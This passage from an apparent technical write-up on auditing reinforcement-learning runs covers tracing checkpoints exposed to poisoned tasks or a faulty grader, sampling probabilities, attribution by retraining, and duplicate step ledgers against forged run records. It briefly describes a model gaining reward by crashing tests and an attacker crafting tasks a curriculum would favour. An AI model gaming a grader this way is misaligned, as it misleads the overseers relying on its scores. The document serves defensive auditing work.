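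Restarts can also break the link between a checkpoint and its environment records. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes a training run that looked normal but had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed the checkpoints of the two. Two checks exposed the problem, one for leftover checkpoints at the start and one comparing the number of rollouts with the expected total. Run 27 should have 512,000 rollouts, from 1,000 steps with eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. If a machine failure at step 650 sent it back to checkpoint 600, repeating 50 steps would add 25,600 rollouts. The record should list the restart to explain the difference. The repeated steps may also have drawn different tasks.

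### Poisoned tasks

The search is less certain when only a few tasks are faulty. Suppose 20 of repo-repair's 1,000 tasks are poisoned, and each step draws 64 distinct tasks at random. A checkpoint was trained without poisoned tasks only if no earlier step drew any of the 20.

With N tasks, k of them poisoned and m drawn per step, the probability that one step avoids them all is:

q = C(N − k, m) ÷ C(N, m)

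C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For repo-repair, most of the terms cancel:

q = (936 × 935 × … × 917) ÷ (1,000 × 999 × … × 981) ≈ 0.26

Each fraction is the probability that one poisoned task is left out, given that the earlier ones were. This is 936/1,000 for the first, 935/999 for the second, and so on. If the draws at different steps are independent, the probability that s steps all avoid the poisoned tasks is q^s, which is about 2 in a million for ten steps.

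| Poisoned tasks | One step avoids them all | Ten steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 52% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 72% | 4% | Practically 0 |
| 20 | 26% | 0.0002% | Practically 0 |

Under uniform sampling, even a single poisoned task has almost certainly been drawn by checkpoint 100. A record that run 27 used task set 60c9 is so enough to treat all ten checkpoints as affected, and a list of the tasks drawn at each step would add little.

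This depends on the task set being small compared with the number of draws. Zarov and colleagues' 147 environments have about 2.2 million tasks in total. If 20 tasks in a set of 2 million were poisoned, a run of 1,000 steps with 64 draws each would have a 53% chance of drawing none of them. The lab would need the list of draws to know whether the run had used a poisoned task.

The calculation fails even for a small set if a curriculum chooses tasks according to the model's progress. Zarov and colleagues sample environments more often while the model's scores in them are changing. Suppose run 27 skips tasks that the model always fails, and all 20 poisoned tasks are too hard for it until step 650. Checkpoints 100 to 600 would be clean, and the last four could be affected. An investigator with only a record of the task set would have to suspect all ten. An attacker who knew the curriculum could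 also design tasks that it would choose often.

The list of draws takes up so little space that there is no good reason to leave it out, even when sampling is uniform. At 64 tasks per step, run 27 makes 64,000 draws, and storing a 32-byte digest for each takes about 2 megabytes.

A drawn task doesn't always affect the weights. In training methods that compare attempts at the same task, a task on which every attempt gets the same reward contributes nothing to the update. An investigator could check for this using the rewards in the rollout log, and so can sometimes clear a checkpoint whose training run drew a poisoned task.

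### How much the bad rewards changed the model

The search identifies the checkpoints trained with grader 1.4, but it doesn't measure how much the grader harmed them. The harm may often be very small. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) deliberately corrupted observations, actions, rewards and episode endings passing between simulated control tasks and a training program. Of the 728 faulty runs with normal-looking learning curves, 723 also produced models that performed within or above the usual range. Nearly all of them still ended with different weights. But these were small control models that couldn't trigger the faults to increase their reward, whereas a model trained with grader 1.4 can do so by crashing the tests.

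Nautiyal tested whether software could trace a behaviour back to the rollouts that produced it. After a short warm-up that introduced a pair of nonsense words, a 1.5-billion-parameter model received extra reward for answering one with the other. In a closely matched earlier setup, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect, which is good evidence that the rewarded ones were responsible.

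Methods that estimate each rollout's influence from its gradient did much worse. They appeared to find the right training steps at over four times the rate of chance, but ranking steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour, did about as well. The results for individual rollouts changed from one run to the next, and even when the same model generated new answers. The test covered only one small model and one artificial behaviour, but a lab shouldn't clear a checkpoint based on such an estimate.

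Retraining is more reliable but takes far more compute. For run 27, the lab could return to checkpoint 400 and repeat the last 600 steps with grader 1.3, which means generating another 307,200 rollouts. One repeat might be inconclusive, since three runs with identical settings in Nautiyal's main experiment produced the planted behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. A first step that takes less compute is to count how often each affected checkpoint crashes the test run, with checkpoint 400 for comparison.

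Nautiyal's training logs kept only hashes of the rollouts, so the analysis of individual rollouts had to use newly generated ones. The lab should therefore keep run 27's rollouts in full, at least until it is confident it won't need them.

### Whether the recorder was honest

The training platform signs the run record, so anyone who controls the platform could sign a false one. They could leave out grader 1.4 or give 701 as its first step, and the signature would still be valid.

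Keeping a second record elsewhere makes this harder. Gou and Lu's "step ledger" records every step twice, once beside the environment and once beside the trainer, and compares the two records. It caught all 585 runs in which they had corrupted the data between the environment and the trainer, and identified the first wrong value each time. It raised no false alarms, and on the simplest task it added a median of 3% to training time. A threshold on the learning curve, a check many teams would use, caught at most one faulty run in ten unless every value was wrong.

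In repo-repair, signed rollouts from the machines that run the grader could serve as the second record, provided they include the grader's digest and the trainer's operators can't access the signing keys. To hide grader 1.4, an operator would then have to alter both records. Comparing the records wouldn't catch a fault inside the grader, or help if one person controlled both sets of machines.

Someone could also skip the run record entirely, and then a search for 91ab would find nothing. The lab can check for missing records by listing every checkpoint in storage and matching the digests against the subjects of its run records. Any checkpoint without a record should count as affected until someone can explain where it came from.
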